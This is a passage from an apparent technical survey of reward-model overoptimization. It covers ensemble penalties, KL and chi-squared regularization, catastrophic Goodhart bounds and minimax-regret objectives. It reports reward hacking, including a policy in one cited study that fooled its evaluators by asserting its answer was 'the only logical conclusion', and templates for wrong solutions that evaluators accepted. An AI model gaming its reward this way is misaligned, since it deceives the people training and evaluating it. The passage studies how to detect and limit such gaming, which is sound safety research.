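A search for high scores then magnifies the remaining error. Suppose a system picks the response with the highest mean score out of K, and that the error z in the mean has tails no heavier than those of a bell curve with variance v. The overestimate of the chosen response can't exceed the largest of the K errors, max z. For any positive number t, the average of exp(t · max z) is at most the sum of the K averages of exp(tz), and the assumption about tails limits each of those to exp(t²v/2). Because the exponential curves upward, exp(t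 · E[max z]) is no larger than the average of exp(t · max z). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

E[max z] ≤ (log K)/t + tv/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 log K / v), where it equals √(2v log K). So, on average, the system overestimates its chosen response by at most this amount, apart from any constant offset for the prompt. Afrin and Shihab also show that, on average, the chosen response falls short of the best of the K by at most twice this amount.

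With σ² = 1, the limits on the overestimate are:

| Ensemble | Variance of the error in the mean | Limit for K = 32 | Limit for K = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 1 | 2.63 | 3.72 |
| Five members, ρ = 0.6 | 0.68 | 2.17 | 3.07 |
| Unlimited members, ρ = 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.04 | 2.88 |
| Five members, ρ = 0 | 0.2 | 1.18 | 1.67 |

The limit grows slowly with the search, but using an ensemble of correlated members doesn't lower it much. A system with five members and a correlation of 0.6 can search about 160 responses before its limit is as high as a single reward model's at 32, so the ensemble offsets only about a fivefold increase in search.

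These are upper limits, and the actual overestimate in Afrin and Shihab's simulations never exceeded 56% of them. The assumption about tails is more worrying, because a reward model with rare but enormous errors would violate it. The theorem also covers searches that react to earlier scores, but only if, given the search's history, the errors still average zero and their tails stay within the same limit. Policy training can break that condition, because training moves the policy toward whatever errors it finds.

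### Audits of real reward models

Afrin and Shihab also measured these quantities in real ensembles. In one audit, reward models from up to three families chose among 32 responses from a small language model. A separate reward model from the Llama family stood in for the true reward.

| Language model | Members | Effective size | Overestimate of the chosen response | Shortfall from the best response |
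|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.19 | 1.80 |
| SmolLM2 | 4 | 1.56 | 0.80 | 1.62 |
| Qwen-0.5B | 1 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.72 |
| Qwen-0.5B | 4 | 1.49 | 0.69 | 1.45 |

Four ensemble members were worth about one and a half independent ones. The ensembles reduced the overestimate by 33% and 46%, but the shortfall by only 10% and 16%. So their scores were less inflated, but the responses they chose were not much better.

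The ensemble's effective size may be higher than this result suggests, because the stand-in for the true reward also has errors. If the stand-in scores a response too high, every member of the ensemble appears to score that response too low, so the stand-in's error looks like one the members share. Afrin and Shihab show that two stand-ins with independent errors would solve this problem, because the developer could count only the errors that appear against both. In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625, a single noisy stand-in gave estimates as high as 1.626, while a pair gave 0.623.

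Real stand-ins may not meet that condition. Afrin and Shihab compared two larger reward models from different families and found that their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on math problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where developers most need a learned reward.

A stand-in trained on the same preferences as the ensemble can also hide errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found less reward hacking when they evaluated policies with a reward model trained on those preferences than when they used a general language model. The same problem affects a comparison in *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026), which merged specialized copies of a reward model's layers into a single model. The merged model generally led to higher gold scores than ensembles of four reward models using the mean, the worst-member rule or the variance-penalty rule. But the gold model was trained on the same preference data, so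 the comparison can't detect mistakes that every model learned from those data.

Afrin and Shihab's other audit avoids the issue by using GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems whose answers a program can check. Five reward models chose among 32 answers to each of 120 problems, and 44 of the problems had at least one correct answer. The ensemble mean picked a correct answer for 12 problems, the worst-member rule and a penalty on disagreement for 13 each, and the best single reward model for 9. The two pessimistic rules therefore each missed 31 problems for which a correct answer was available. The language model was very weak and the differences are too small to rank the rules, but the results don't suggest that penalizing disagreement finds the errors that matter most.

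Measuring shared error precisely would also take a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab derived a formal bound on the error that uses checked answers and doesn't assume normally distributed tails. With 80 prompts the bound was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs of responses.

Using models from more companies doesn't solve the problem either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on whether one sentence follows from another, counting the majority view of 100 people as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent ones and limits any larger panel of this kind to about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced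 fewer than one such item. Unanimous answers were right only 90.9% of the time. People disagreed about many of the items, so some of these errors may be reasonable minority readings. Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested a varied ensemble during policy training. They rewarded a language model for GSM8K solutions that an evaluating model judged correct. With one evaluator, accuracy rose and then collapsed as the policy learned to assert that its answer was the only logical conclusion. Averaging the judgments of four evaluators from different model families made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse. The policy found templates for wrong solutions that most of the evaluators accepted. When Rentschler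 and Roberts instead used a single evaluator and gave it the correct answers to 1% of the training problems, accuracy declined only slightly. Afrin and Shihab's proof would lead one to expect that a little outside information would help more than extra evaluators.

### Measuring unfamiliarity instead of disagreement

Some methods detect unfamiliar responses directly. *From Curiosity to Caution* describes one that needs only one reward model. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal representation of a response, using only responses that the language model typically writes. Its predictions are therefore accurate for familiar responses and poor for unfamiliar ones. In best-of-n selection, the method subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the reward, a penalty the paper calls caution.

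The researchers trained the small network on GSM8K problems and then also tested it on MATH-500, a set of harder math problems, and BigBench-Hard, which covers other kinds of reasoning. With 512 responses per problem, the accuracy of the selected answers was:

| Test | Reward model alone | Caution alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
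| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

On BigBench-Hard, selecting responses by the reward model alone reached 17.3% with a smaller search, then fell to 1.7% as the search grew. On both of the harder tests, selecting by familiarity alone worked better than combining familiarity with the reward model. This is strong evidence that very high reward-model scores on those tests came mostly from error, and one reward model was enough to detect it.

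When the small network learned to predict the output of a random network instead of the reward model's representation, the best accuracy on GSM8K with 512 responses was 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the standard method in the same experiment. Larger networks predicted familiar responses more accurately but gave slightly worse results, because they also predicted strange responses well.

Caution can catch an error that every member of an ensemble would make if the response is unfamiliar, but it is much less likely to catch a shared error on familiar responses. Lists, for example, are a familiar form of answer, so caution might not have stopped Eisenstein and colleagues' assistant from overusing them. Caution can also penalize a response for the wrong reason. It moved one wrong solution from first to 996th out of 1,000, but probably because the solution ignored the required format rather than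 because it was wrong. The paper's theoretical guarantee excludes such problems by assuming that the true reward depends only on familiar features and that the learned reward handles those features correctly.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* penalizes disagreement among models and among simulated annotators by dividing an action's estimated value by a number that grows with both. In a ten-by-ten grid with three traps that gave a deceptive reward, the penalty reduced visits to the traps over 100 episodes from about 4,290 to 274. It also reduced the average reward from 165.9 to 1.2. Most of that loss was desirable, because the reward had come from the traps. But reaching the goal earned 10 points, so the penalized agent seems to have reached it only rarely.

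Afrin and Shihab's result means developers can't use the models' scores to verify this method's assumption that reward errors tend to be larger where measured uncertainty is larger. Annotators provide outside information, but their disagreement can't reveal a mistake they all make.

### When the true reward is missing

Shared error undermines each explanation of pessimism differently. Under ambiguity aversion, the plausible set protects an agent only if it contains the true reward, or at least a function that gives each overrated response a suitably low score. The habits that Eisenstein and colleagues found show that real ensembles can fail to meet even the weaker condition. Developers can widen the set, which is roughly the effect of caution, but the amount of protection then depends on their judgment of how wrong the scores could be, and they can't get that judgment from the ensemble.

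Risk aversion does not protect an agent whose posterior gives no weight to the true reward, because the agent measures disagreement only among wrong reward functions.

Expected-value reasoning has an advantage over ensemble penalties because shrinking a score toward the average reduces the shared error along with everything else, which the penalties can't do. But the right amount of shrinkage depends on how large the shared error is. Suppose a very large ensemble agrees perfectly, and its scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 2 across responses. If differences in true reward account for 1.6 of that variance and both true reward and error follow bell curves, a response that scores 4 has an expected true reward of 3.2. If they account for only 0.5, its expected true reward is 1. Adding more reward models of the same kind would never show which is right, so the Bayesian's answer still depends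 on her prior. An agent that relied on disagreement to measure error would find none and leave the score at 4.

Nobody knows the odds of a shared error, and more scores won't reveal them, which is a good reason to describe uncertainty about a learned reward as ambiguity. But pessimistic ensembles then seem a poor form of ambiguity aversion, because they penalize disagreement, which comes from errors that averaging already reduces, and ignore the shared error. An ambiguity-averse agent would be most careful with responses that nobody has checked, even if every reward model agreed about them. Checking more of those responses would help under any of the three views, because the results could remove functions from a plausible set, correct the weights in a posterior, or show how far to shrink a score.

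## Reward errors too large for the drift penalty

The KL penalty can offset an error that every member of an ensemble shares, because it discourages a policy from giving rare responses more often, whatever their scores. But for a response with probability p under the reference policy, it can offset an error of at most β log(1/p), which grows very slowly as p shrinks. How well the penalty works therefore depends on how often reward models make errors above this limit.

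### True reward at a given distance

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true reward changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judges and labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers used 90% of these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n selection.

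They defined the distance d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n selection, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 responses gives about 5.9 nats. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural.) If the starting policy's gold reward is 0, these curves fit the results:

best-of-n selection: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

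In both methods, a reflects the early gains and b the later decline, but their values differ between the methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve declines more slowly and reaches zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

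Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve, including its decline, also fits methods without a separate reward model, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which train a policy directly on the comparisons.

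Most of these experiments used no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added penalties of different strengths, the proxy reward at any given distance rose, but the gold reward still depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty made training settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping early would have.

In theory, the best policy under a KL penalty has the highest proxy reward of any policy at the same distance from the starting policy. In this experiment, the extra proxy reward was all error. The penalty limited how far the policy moved but did not steer it toward better responses. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings. Their training algorithm also limits how much the policy changes in each update, which may already have had some of the penalty's effect.

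Gao and colleagues think the gold reward fell mainly because of responses unlike the training data, such as the overlong summaries that Eisenstein and colleagues found. Ordinary noise can't explain the fall. If true reward and error were independent and normally distributed, as in Smith and Winkler's shrinkage formula, expected true reward would keep rising with the proxy score.

### A large gain in proxy reward for almost no divergence

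A policy can also exploit a reward model without moving far. Suppose the reference policy gives a certain response with probability one in a million. The response is of average quality, but the reward model overrates it by 1,000 points. A new policy gives this response 1% of the time and otherwise copies the reference policy. Its KL divergence is

0.01 · log(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 · log(0.99) ≈ 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082 nats.

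The average proxy reward rises by 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 points, and the true reward doesn't change. Picking the better of two sampled responses, a very mild form of selection, would move the policy more than twice as far, by 0.193 nats.

With β = 0.1, the penalty for this change is only 0.008 points. Training wouldn't stop at 1%, because the best policy under that penalty gives the overrated response almost every time. Keeping its share below 1% would take a β of about 108. At that β, training would raise the odds of a response that really is one point better than another by less than 1%, so the policy would learn almost nothing.

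*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. A reward is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above t shrinks more slowly, as t grows, than e^(−kt) for every k > 0.

To prove this, they choose a high threshold t and raise the probability of scoring above it to c/t. Since each of those responses scores at least t, the average rises by roughly c or more. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · log(1/P), where P is the reference policy's chance of scoring above t. With a heavy tail, log(1/P) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as the threshold rises. The table shows the divergence needed to raise the average by about 10 points:

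| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding t | KL divergence if P = 1/t³ (heavy tail) | KL divergence if P = e^(−t) (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference policy can't have an average true reward much higher or lower than the reference policy's. The proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while the true reward stays about the same, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. They find a similar result, under slightly stronger conditions, for a system that keeps only responses scoring above a high threshold, so the problem isn't limited to KL divergence.

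The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. With a fixed β, Kwa and colleagues think the proxy reward and the KL divergence would more likely grow together, possibly with some gain in true reward. They are more worried about training that adjusts β to hold the divergence near a target. Once the proxy reward is large, a policy trained this way gains more from making its reward hacks more extreme than from keeping its other responses good.

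Capping the reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but it would distort some goals, such as profit from stock trading, where rare, very large gains and losses matter.

### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 responses from a chat model. The smaller model's scores and Starling's scores for the chat responses were close to a bell curve, which has light tails. One outlier made it unclear whether Starling's scores for random tokens had heavy tails.

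Random samples rarely include extreme cases, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one they found was extremely improbable under the chat model. Using it 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03 points, at a KL divergence of about 13.4 nats, which is very different from the example with the 1,000-point error. However, the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, and results from two older reward models don't establish how current ones behave.

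Even light-tailed errors can cause failure if they depend on the quality of the response. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true reward follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model makes errors only on responses whose true reward is between −1 and 1, and these errors average zero with a standard deviation of 2. Selecting for extremely high scores then almost always yields one of these mediocre responses, because very large errors are more common than equally large true rewards. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a similar dependence explains the decline Gao and colleagues observed.

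So the evidence for catastrophic Goodhart in real reward models is weak, but the evidence for ordinary overoptimization under a KL penalty is strong.

### Penalizing the ratio instead of its logarithm

In the example with the 1,000-point error, the new policy gives the overrated response 10,000 times as often as the reference policy does. KL divergence uses the logarithm of this ratio, which is only 9.2. The chi-squared divergence, χ², uses the ratio itself, averaging π/π_ref over the new policy's responses and subtracting one. The same 1% shift has a chi-squared divergence of about 100, compared with a KL divergence of 0.08. With a chi-squared penalty of weight 0.1, the best policy gives the overrated response only about 0.5% of the time.

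Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that chi-squared divergence is the right measure because it limits how much a reward model's accuracy can deteriorate when the policy changes. (They include a factor of one half in its definition, so the shift costs about 50 in their units.) Let e(y) be the error in a response's score, and let ε be the square root of the average of e² under the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

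E_π[|e|] = E_π_ref[(π/π_ref) · |e|] ≤ ε · √(1 + χ²).

In the example, ε is √(0.000001 × 1,000²) = 1, so the limit is √101, or about 10. The actual average overestimate is also 10.

KL divergence gives no such limit. Suppose the overrated response has a probability of one in a trillion and an error of a million points, which keeps ε at 1. Giving this response 1% of the time now requires a KL divergence of 0.22 nats instead of 0.08, but the average overestimate rises from 10 points to 10,000.

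To apply the idea, Huang and colleagues change one formula in DPO. The standard method treats β log(π/π_ref) as a response's reward, and theirs treats β(π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref)) as the reward. The ratio π/π_ref then grows roughly in proportion to reward instead of exponentially. They trained a model with a billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4o judged how often its summaries beat a baseline:

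| β | Passes through the data | Chi-squared method | Standard DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting, a β of 0.05 and one pass over the data, the difference between the chi-squared method and standard DPO is within the noise. At a β of 0.005, standard DPO collapsed, while the chi-squared method got only slightly worse. The chi-squared method still got worse after four passes at a β of 0.05, so it reduces overoptimization but doesn't eliminate it. Huang and colleagues also prove that their method is competitive with any policy that the data cover well, if rewards have a limited range and the model can represent the best penalized policy. They don't know how to find the best β from data alone.

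### Penalizing unusual states

An agent that acts over many steps can end up in a very unusual situation through a series of almost normal actions. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) illustrates this with a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures the patient's health, but the proxy gives too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step can stay close to it in its actions while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

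Laidlaw and colleagues therefore apply the penalty to how often the agent visits each combination of state and action. They assume that proxy and true reward have a positive correlation ρ under the reference policy. If we rescale both rewards to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 there, then

proxy = ρ · true + √(1 − ρ²) · w,

where w is the part of the proxy that is uncorrelated with true reward. It also has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Under a new policy, the average of w can rise by at most √χ², so

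gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)) / ρ.

If the correlation is 0.8, for example, any gain in proxy reward above 0.6 · √χ² guarantees a gain in true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can give such a guarantee in general.

They tested the penalties on several tasks. The table shows the true reward for four of those tasks; higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

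| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on actions | Chi-squared on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as on actions |

For glucose control, penalties on actions did no better than the reference policy, while a chi-squared penalty on states and actions came close to the −43.4 reached by training on the true reward. A KL penalty on states and actions reached −48.9, so most of the gain came from including the states. For a chatbot that writes a single reply, penalizing actions is the same as penalizing states and actions, and chi-squared did only slightly better than KL. Each penalty's result uses the strength that gave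 the highest true reward, which developers normally couldn't identify.

### Penalizing only what the data don't support

All of these penalties also discourage some responses that the reward model scores correctly. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, try to avoid this by penalizing only responses unlike those in the comparison data. Their reward model also learns to predict the next token of responses in the comparison data. If a policy writes a token with almost no predicted probability, the method gives that step the lowest possible value, while other tokens keep their ordinary values.

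This test identifies less reliable scores. Dai and colleagues compared the policy's responses with the initial model's and checked whether the proxy reward model agreed with a gold model about which was better. The two models agreed 75.9% of the time when the responses contained only supported tokens, but 58.1% of the time when they included unsupported ones. Guessing would give 50%.

They then trained policies with proxy reward models of three sizes. With their method, gold reward kept rising and ended higher than with a KL penalty, the worst-member rule or the variance-penalty rule. Policies could also move further from the starting model without overoptimizing than under a KL penalty.

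The method resembles maxmin over a set of possible scores, where supported responses have certain scores and all others could score as low as possible. Its main weakness is treating the scores of supported responses as certain, because this means that, like the caution penalty, it can miss errors on familiar kinds of answer. The experiments also used a gold reward model instead of people, whose preferences are less consistent.

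### When the reference policy is only a prediction

Staying close to the reference policy is safe only if that policy makes harmful behavior sufficiently unlikely. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a model trained to predict people's behavior may not do this. Suppose a trusted person would never take a certain action. A predictor with limited data can't be sure of this, so it might give the action a probability of one in a million. A policy that takes the action 1% of the time then has a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats from the predictor, but an infinite divergence from the person.

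Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian predictor that considers every computable hypothesis about the person and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For each hypothesis, there is another that makes the same predictions until some new event, then predicts that the person will pursue the agent's reward. If this change adds 100 bits to the program, the second hypothesis starts with at least 2^(−100) times the weight of the first. Data from before the event can't lower that ratio, because both hypotheses made the same predictions.

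After the event, an agent can therefore switch to a policy with nearly the highest possible reward, with a total KL divergence of at most 100 bits, or about 69 nats. With β = 0.1, the penalty over the rest of the agent's life totals at most 6.9 points. More data about the person would help only by making simple new events harder to find, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

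Real language models at best approximate such a predictor. Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned a policy with a penalty for drifting from the open model Mixtral. Mixtral does not readily rule out simple behaviors, and they found that the policy exploited this. The result was bad but not catastrophic. The experiment also doesn't establish that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple, which the theoretical argument requires. Cohen and colleagues propose as a remedy a reference policy that asks a person for help when it is uncertain, but no practical version exists yet.

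### Current use of the KL penalty

Recent papers still describe the KL penalty as common when the reward comes from a reward model. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) states that developers often add it to keep text fluent and varied.

Practice is more divided when a program checks the answers. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) describes the penalty as common there too, and *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) includes it in its objective. *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (2025) keeps the penalty but allows the reference policy to be a moving average of recent policies. A moving average weakens the restriction because the reference policy then follows the policy being trained.

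Other papers write the objective without a KL penalty. They include *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025), *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) and *Soft-SVeRL* (2026). They show that the penalty is no longer a standard part of every objective. But a published objective may leave out details of the actual training, and research papers are weak evidence of what the largest AI companies do.

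Ambiguity aversion is less necessary with automatic checks because their errors are bounded. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, no response can be overrated by more than 1 point, which rules out heavy tails. A moderate drift penalty can also cover the errors that remain. If the check accepts a wrong answer whose probability p is one in a million, the penalty β log(1/p) reaches 1 point when β is about 0.07. For a flaw that affects one response in a hundred, β has to be about 0.22.

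But a policy trained without any penalty has nothing to offset such errors. If a set of tests misses a bug, programs with that bug earn full reward. *Soft-SVeRL* describes exact checks as "reliable and not directly manipulable by the policy", but it studies tasks where exact checks are unavailable or insufficient and have to be replaced by a learned verifier, whose scores can be wrong.

### What this means for the ambiguity reading

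The proof that the KL penalty is a worst-case rule over the set D still holds despite these failures, but they strengthen the earlier objection that D describes doubt about the reward poorly.

Cohen and colleagues argue that D can also change in the wrong direction. In a new situation, a predictor that is uncertain about what a person would do spreads its probability over more actions, including harmful ones. This raises p for the harmful actions and lowers the penalty on them, β log(1/p), so the penalty protects least when the predictor is most uncertain. An ambiguity-averse agent should instead become more cautious in an unfamiliar situation.

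Current practice gives mixed support to the ambiguity reading. Dropping the penalty when a program checks the answers makes sense if the penalty was there to account for doubt about a learned reward. But *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* keeps the penalty even though its reward is correct by definition. *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* instead justifies keeping the penalty as a way to prevent excessive drift and stabilize training on limited data.

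A chi-squared penalty fits the ambiguity reading better. Suppose an imagined adversary may subtract any error e(y) from the rewards, as long as e averages zero and has a root-mean-square size of at most λ under the reference policy. The most it can subtract from a policy's expected reward is λ√χ², again by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, so

E_π[r] − λ√χ² = min over e of E_π[r − e].

Laidlaw and colleagues derive this objective, with λ equal to the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. Here the size of the set depends on evidence about ρ. If ρ rises from 0.6 to 0.9, λ falls from 0.8 to 0.44 times the proxy's standard deviation. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this framework.

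Developers still have to estimate λ, and rare errors make that difficult. If they checked 10,000 responses from the reference policy, they would have a 99% chance of missing the one-in-a-million response with the 1,000-point error. They might then estimate a typical error of 0.1 when the correct figure is at least 1. With λ = 0.1, the penalty would allow for an average overestimate of 1 point after the 1% shift, but the actual average would be 10 points.

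## Worst-case reward or worst-case regret?

Developers can guard against rarer and larger reward errors by enlarging the plausible set, but this also makes a maxmin agent more cautious. Critics of ambiguity aversion usually object that it makes agents too cautious to be useful. One reply is that the excess caution comes from judging each policy by the lowest reward it might earn, and that an agent can take unknown odds seriously without using that standard.

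Suppose one plausible reward model scores a detailed answer at −10 and a brief one at −9.9, and another scores them at 8 and 1. Maxmin picks the brief answer, which gains 0.1 points under the harsher model and loses 7 under the other. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) describes the same problem in planning energy infrastructure. If costs are high in one disaster scenario whatever the planners do, that scenario determines the plan, even when the choice of plan makes almost no difference to those costs.

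### Regret as the standard

Minimax regret, which Savage described in 1951 without endorsing it, compares each policy with the best policy under the same reward function. If R is the plausible set, the largest regret of a policy π is

max over r in R of { max over π′ of E_π′[r] − E_π[r] },

and the agent picks the policy for which this is smallest. The detailed answer has a regret of 0.1 under the harsher model and 0 under the other. The brief one has regrets of 0 and 7, so the agent gives the detailed answer.

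Maxmin guarantees a minimum reward, whereas minimax regret limits how far a policy can fall short of the best one. As Regan and Boutilier (2012) point out in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, if a policy's largest regret is 2, no other policy can beat it by more than 2 points under any reward function in the set.

Regret also avoids the problem of zero points, because adding a constant to every score from one reward model raises the scores of the policy and its rivals equally, so the differences between them stay the same. In the earlier example, one model scored responses C and D at 2 and 1, and another scored them at 0 and 3. The largest regret is 3 for C and 1 for D, and adding 10 to both of the second model's scores doesn't change either value.

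Anderson and Zachary compared the two rules on random problems with two equally likely scenarios and three options, drawing every cost independently between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 when they minimized the worst cost and 0.329 when they minimized the worst regret. Always picking the option with the lowest average cost would give 0.325 on these problems, only 0.004 less than minimizing the worst regret.

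But minimax regret can make an agent bolder than an ordinary average would. Suppose again that three reward models score response A at 4, 4 and 4 and response B at 9, 5 and 1. The largest regret is 5 for A and 3 for B, so an agent that must choose one response picks B. It would still pick B if the scores were 9, 1 and 1, even though two of the three models would then score A higher and B's mean would be only 3.7. The agent picks B because of the single score of 9, which would have no effect under maxmin. That is worrying in a safeguard against reward models that sometimes score a response far too high.

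### Two responses and an error budget

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) compares the two standards for language models. Because users differ in what they want, the paper starts with distributions over reward functions. The plausible set contains every distribution within a certain Wasserstein distance of the learned reward. This distance measures how far the rewards must move to turn one distribution into another. A policy's expected reward depends only on the average reward, so the set can be reduced to the reward functions whose absolute differences from the learned reward, summed over all responses to a prompt, are at most a budget δ.

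Two responses have learned rewards of 1 and 0, the adversary has a budget of 2, and the policy picks the better-scored response with probability q. Under worst-case reward, the adversary does the most damage by subtracting the whole budget from the more probable response's reward. If q is at least one half, the policy's worst-case expected reward is q − 2q = −q, which is highest at q = 0.5. The even mix would also be best if the scores were reversed, so the ranking doesn't affect which policy this rule selects.

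Under worst-case regret, the adversary can add 2 points to the second response, making the rewards 1 and 2. A policy that chooses the first response with probability q then earns 2 − q, so its regret is q. If the adversary instead adds 2 points to the first response, the rewards are 3 and 0, and the regret is 3(1 − q). The policy minimizes the larger of the two regrets by making them equal, at q = 0.75.

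| Policy | Expected learned reward | Worst-case reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the better-scored response | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 75% better-scored, 25% other | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| 50% each | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

The even mix has higher worst-case regret than trusting the learned reward completely, because the better-scored response could be 3 points ahead and the policy would still give it only half the time.

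For any number of responses, the largest regret is

δ + max over i of (r_i − δ π_i) − E_π[r],

where r_i is the learned reward of response i and π_i is its probability. The adversary can achieve this by adding its whole budget to one response, the one with the highest r_i − δ π_i. This response scores well but the policy rarely gives it. The best policy lowers r_i − δ π_i to the same level for every response it hedges with and gives any remaining probability to the top response. With three responses that score 1, 0.5 and 0 and a budget of 2, their probabilities are 58%, 33% and 8%. Worst-case reward gives each a third. In general, it divides probability equally among some number of top responses, so it uses the ranking only to decide which ones to include.

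Wang and colleagues prove that if the true rewards rank the responses in the same order as the learned rewards, the regret policy earns at least as much true reward as the worst-case-reward policy. This is a weak argument for regret, because always giving the top response would do even better when the order is right. In the two-response example, if the true rewards are 1 and 0, the regret policy earns 0.75 and the even mix earns 0.5. If they are 0 and 1, the regret policy earns only 0.25. The theorem's assumption excludes reward hacking, in which a mediocre response outranks a good one.

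### A bonus for neglected responses

Wang and colleagues turn the formula into a training method by modifying group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, scores them, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The new method changes only the scores.

Differentiating the regret formula shows that raising the probability of the adversary's target response reduces the regret by an extra δ per unit of probability, so that response gets a bonus of δ on top of its learned reward. The correction never lowers a score, so it is not pessimistic in the usual sense. It rewards good alternatives that the policy rarely produces, which keeps the policy from concentrating on a single response.

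A language model has too many possible responses for the method to find the adversary's true target, so it works from a sampled group. The "hard" version gives the whole bonus to the sampled response with the highest r_i − δ π_i. The "soft" version divides the bonus among the sampled responses, with larger shares for higher values. Because individual responses have tiny probabilities, both versions rescale the probabilities to add up to one within the group. Sampling and rescaling make the calculation workable, but the exact results for two or three responses no longer strictly apply.

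The budget can also grow during training, in proportion to the policy's KL divergence from the initial model. The divergence then sets the size of the plausible set rather than entering the objective as a penalty. Wang and colleagues justify this with an inequality under which the policy's average reward error is at most a multiple of the KL divergence plus a constant. The constant depends on the average of an exponential function of the error under the initial model. If the errors are heavy-tailed, that average is infinite and the inequality places no limit on the policy's average error. A budget based on KL divergence therefore doesn't guard against heavy-tailed errors, and neither does the KL penalty.

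### What the benchmark found

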